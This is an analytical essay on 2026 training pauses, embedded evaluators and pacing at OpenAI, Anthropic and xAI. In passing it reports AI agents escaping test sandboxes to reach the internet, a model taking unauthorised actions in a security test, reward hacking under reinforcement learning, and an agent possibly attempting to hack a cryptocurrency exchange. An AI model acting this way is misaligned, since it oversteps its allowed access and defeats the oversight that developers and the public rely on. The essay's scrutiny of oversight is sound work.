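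These measures soon failed. On 20 September an agent under test, which was not supposed to have internet access, sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this five days later and said it had again stopped training its most advanced models. Micah Carroll, who leads its preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped", meaning that nobody was running them. This was stricter than the August halt, when testing and smaller runs had continued.

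OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It did not say so publicly until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on the company's announcements, including a rival deciding whether to pause too, would have believed that OpenAI's training was still paused. That delay is a serious problem if companies are ever to slow down together.

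The two halts add up to 25 days, and both were responses to something that had already gone wrong. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who runs a nonprofit on AI standards, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions. Adler also said that companies had yet to use the extra time to build serious preventive controls. The September escape suggests he was right about the controls.

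### Anthropic's pause and its delayed model

Around 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model had continued to believe it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

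Both companies traced their accidents partly to reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for cheating on its task. The pauses therefore had a practical purpose, because more training in the same environments would have kept rewarding the same behavior. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had also been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April, before the July accidents. That move is better evidence of foresight than the pause is, although tighter security also protects Anthropic's trade secrets.

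Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, which dates the delay "from November to January". Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it needed to.

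He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would use up nearly half its lead. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone, so the company did more than its policy required.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on reinforcement learning, in which case the delay would set it back very little. Amodei's description of the delay leaves this possible. He implied that the run would otherwise have started in November, but he did not say what the reserved chips would do in the meantime. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. The risk of exposure is a real deterrent, but only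 if enough employees know the original schedule.

Amodei also announced that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. He described the practice as experimental. Anthropic decides which of its models count and when training has ended, so it could shorten the wait without formally breaking its promise.

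### xAI

When Anthropic disclosed its pause, Nolan counted it as the second leading laboratory to do so, after OpenAI, which implies that xAI had not publicly disclosed one by then. Coverage of the later halts, delays and evaluators does not mention a pause by xAI either. xAI may have slowed some work without announcing it, and articles about its rivals may not cover everything it did. But a company that wanted credit for restraint would have had good reason to announce a pause during these months.

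Musk's known contributions are his three-word endorsement on 12 September and his signature on the White House accord on 29 September. xAI had less occasion to pause, since the accidents that prompted the first halts happened at other companies. This doesn't help its case much, because Musk agreed with Amodei's argument that every company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it.

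### Releases, chips and share sales

| 2026 | Models | Statements and steps on slowing |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview (selected organisations only), Claude Fable 5. xAI: Grok 4.20 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone, then says that an option to slow down would be good for the world. OpenAI calls for an international body |
| Late June and July | New models from all three companies within about a month | Anthropic and OpenAI endorse the employees' letter, and xAI does not |
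| August to 12 September | OpenAI tests Astra before release | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose training pauses. All three chief executives back a slower pace |
| 13 September to early December | Strongest public models by the end: Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. xAI still on the Grok 4 series | OpenAI halts again. Both companies admit evaluators. Anthropic delays its next model |

It is too soon to judge whether the companies have kept to their own statements by comparing the gaps between releases before and after 12 September. A model that went on sale in the autumn may already have been in training, or close to release, when the executives spoke. OpenAI, for example, was testing Astra in August. A delay to pretraining that began in November would probably not affect what customers can buy until well into 2027.

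Holding back a finished model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview and again in November, is easier to observe and loses the company sales. But the company can still use the model to speed up its own research, so restricting a release limits misuse by customers more than it limits recursive self-improvement.

Spending points towards continued growth. Anthropic has made huge commitments to buy computing power, and the SpaceX share sale gave xAI's owner more money to spend. Chips can serve customers and run safety tests as well as train models, so a company can place a large order and still slow down. But the order makes slowing harder, because the company has to pay for it whether or not it has a new model to sell.

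Altman presented OpenAI's postponed share sale as restraint in an interview that *Fortune* released on the day he endorsed pacing, according to Berkowitz. His claim has some merit, since a private company does not have to explain a missed product launch to the stock market. But investors' interest in OpenAI had been disappointing and a sale in 2026 might have gone badly anyway, so the postponement is weak evidence of whether the company was showing restraint.

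Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale and announced the delay to its next model 11 days after trading began, so Amodei's essay cannot have raised the price at which Anthropic sold the shares. The listing also makes a false claim riskier, because shareholders can sue a public company that misleads them about something important. If the six weeks were invented, an investor would have a better legal claim than an ordinary member of the public.

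### Evaluators at Anthropic

Altman and Amodei had both promised on 12 September to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began doing so 33 days later. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR received this access first. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

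*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives six people from METR company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

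METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

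That reason is consistent with wanting a slower pace, since publishing a better training method would help every rival move faster, but it is equally consistent with protecting a commercial lead. Either way, the secrecy creates a lasting problem for pacing, because the evidence that would show the public how fast a company is moving is largely the evidence the company most wants to keep secret. The public therefore has to trust the evaluator's summary.

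Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that nobody should treat METR as one. The essay notes that METR works from a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and theirs. An accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considered METR too small for the job and noted that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

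The point about authority is correct, and the October terms did not change that. The charge of bias looks weaker after November, when METR publicly disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted and reached a more worried conclusion than the company had published. Friendly reviewers could easily have avoided doing either. The concern about size has grown because METR now also works inside OpenAI.

### Evaluators at OpenAI

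OpenAI took 65 days. On 16 November it named four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will spend four months on this inside the company.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The two also have a preliminary agreement to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
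- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The access is much narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Those terms would probably deter an employee from reporting that a manager ignored a warning.

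Apollo's publication rules create a similar obstacle. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo has the valuable right to say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers would still not learn what was left out.

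OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That is reasonable for a pilot, but Altman's pledge was not for a pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but concluded that the programme does not meet the September pledge. He noted that OpenAI tied the programme to the White House accord, whose terms it plausibly meets, and did not mention the pledge.

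He also thought that Goodfire's role looked like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Transluce is a more encouraging choice. In September it said it had found evidence that one of OpenAI's agents may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange, and a company that wanted only friendly assessors would be unlikely to have invited it.

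### Who has checked the pauses

| Claim | Length | First announced by | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first halt | Two weeks from late July, longer for the largest run | OpenAI, 18 August | Outsiders reviewed the accident, and none is known to have confirmed the halt |
| Anthropic's pause | "Several weeks" in the summer | Anthropic, around 1 September | METR engaged to review the incidents, no known confirmation of the pause |
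| OpenAI's second halt | 11 days, to 1 October | OpenAI, 25 September | None known |
| Anthropic's delayed model | At least six weeks, November to January | Amodei, 30 November | None known, but METR has staff inside |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier | Amodei, 30 November | None known, but METR has staff inside |

The public knows about all five mainly from the companies' own statements. The companies are unlikely to have made any of them up, since hundreds of employees would notice. Their scope is less certain, because a company can truthfully announce that it has stopped a training run while it moves the chips and researchers to another one.

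Two of the companies' own measurements could help a little. OpenAI published a record of perplexity scores in November. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, which is another way of expressing perplexity, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and noted that laboratories rarely share such data.

Kaplan explains that the score does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's August halt was to reinforcement learning, so it would not show on the curve. Anthropic's delay is to pretraining and might show as a longer gap before the next point, but a company adds so few points a year that six weeks would be hard to tell from normal variation. The company also supplies the points itself. Inspectors who could read the computing clusters' logs would find out much faster whether a company had slowed down.

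### Hypocrisy, a coordination problem or marketing

The accusation of hypocrisy holds only if someone broke a promise. Altman's pledge on evaluators is the clearest case, because OpenAI's programme falls well short of what he pledged. The accusation is weaker against Anthropic's continued development, since Amodei has openly opposed a pause and said he wants everyone to slow down together. Anthropic's leaked draft bill is more damaging, because in October the company was privately showing Congress something much weaker than Amodei's public essays implied. It changed course only after the text became public and critics attacked it.

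Mowshowitz makes a different complaint, that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence to set an example of safety and so encourages others to race too. Amodei had already answered such criticism by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz grants that it has sometimes made such sacrifices, but thinks that it sometimes has not, and that at other times circumstances forced its decision.

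The case for staying in the race can be put in numbers. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, and 60% if somebody else does. Let *q* be the chance that Anthropic gets there first if it keeps going. Racing then gives a good outcome with probability

0.8*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) = 0.6 + 0.2*q*,

compared with 0.6 if Anthropic stops alone. With *q* at one third, racing raises the odds from 60% to about 67%.

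The calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence does not make anyone else more reckless. If it makes the whole field hurry and that lowers everyone's chances by more than 0.2*q*, about 7 percentage points here, Anthropic does more harm by staying than by leaving. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, so his disagreement with Mowshowitz is largely about the size of that effect. The 80% is also a weak point, because OpenAI and xAI could each put themselves in Anthropic's place and reach the same answer, and the three companies cannot all be the safest developer.

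Nolan observed that two companies preparing enormous share sales seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. This is probably true, but Anthropic would publicise its pauses just as eagerly if its concern for safety were sincere. Amodei's strategy depends on the company getting credit for good behaviour, which he expects to attract recruits and put pressure on rivals.

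A coordination problem explains the broad pattern best. Both companies accepted only delays short enough to preserve a normal lead, and both asked for rules that would bind their rivals. But this explanation works only where competition constrained a company's choices. No rival forced OpenAI to restrict which employees its assessors may talk to, or to wait three weeks before saying that training had resumed. Lifting the restriction and announcing the resumption sooner would have delayed OpenAI very little.

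The next few months will test the companies' commitment to a slower pace better than anything in 2026. Anthropic's delay is due to end in January, and Amodei has said he would extend it if necessary. Extending it because the security work was unfinished, just after a rival had released a stronger model, would be evidence of commitment, since the commercial harm would outweigh any good publicity. An old project schedule showing that the run had always been planned for January would be evidence against it. For OpenAI, the test is whether it widens access once the pilots end. xAI agreed under the White House accord to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and it could begin by naming the auditor and publishing what the auditor is allowed to see.
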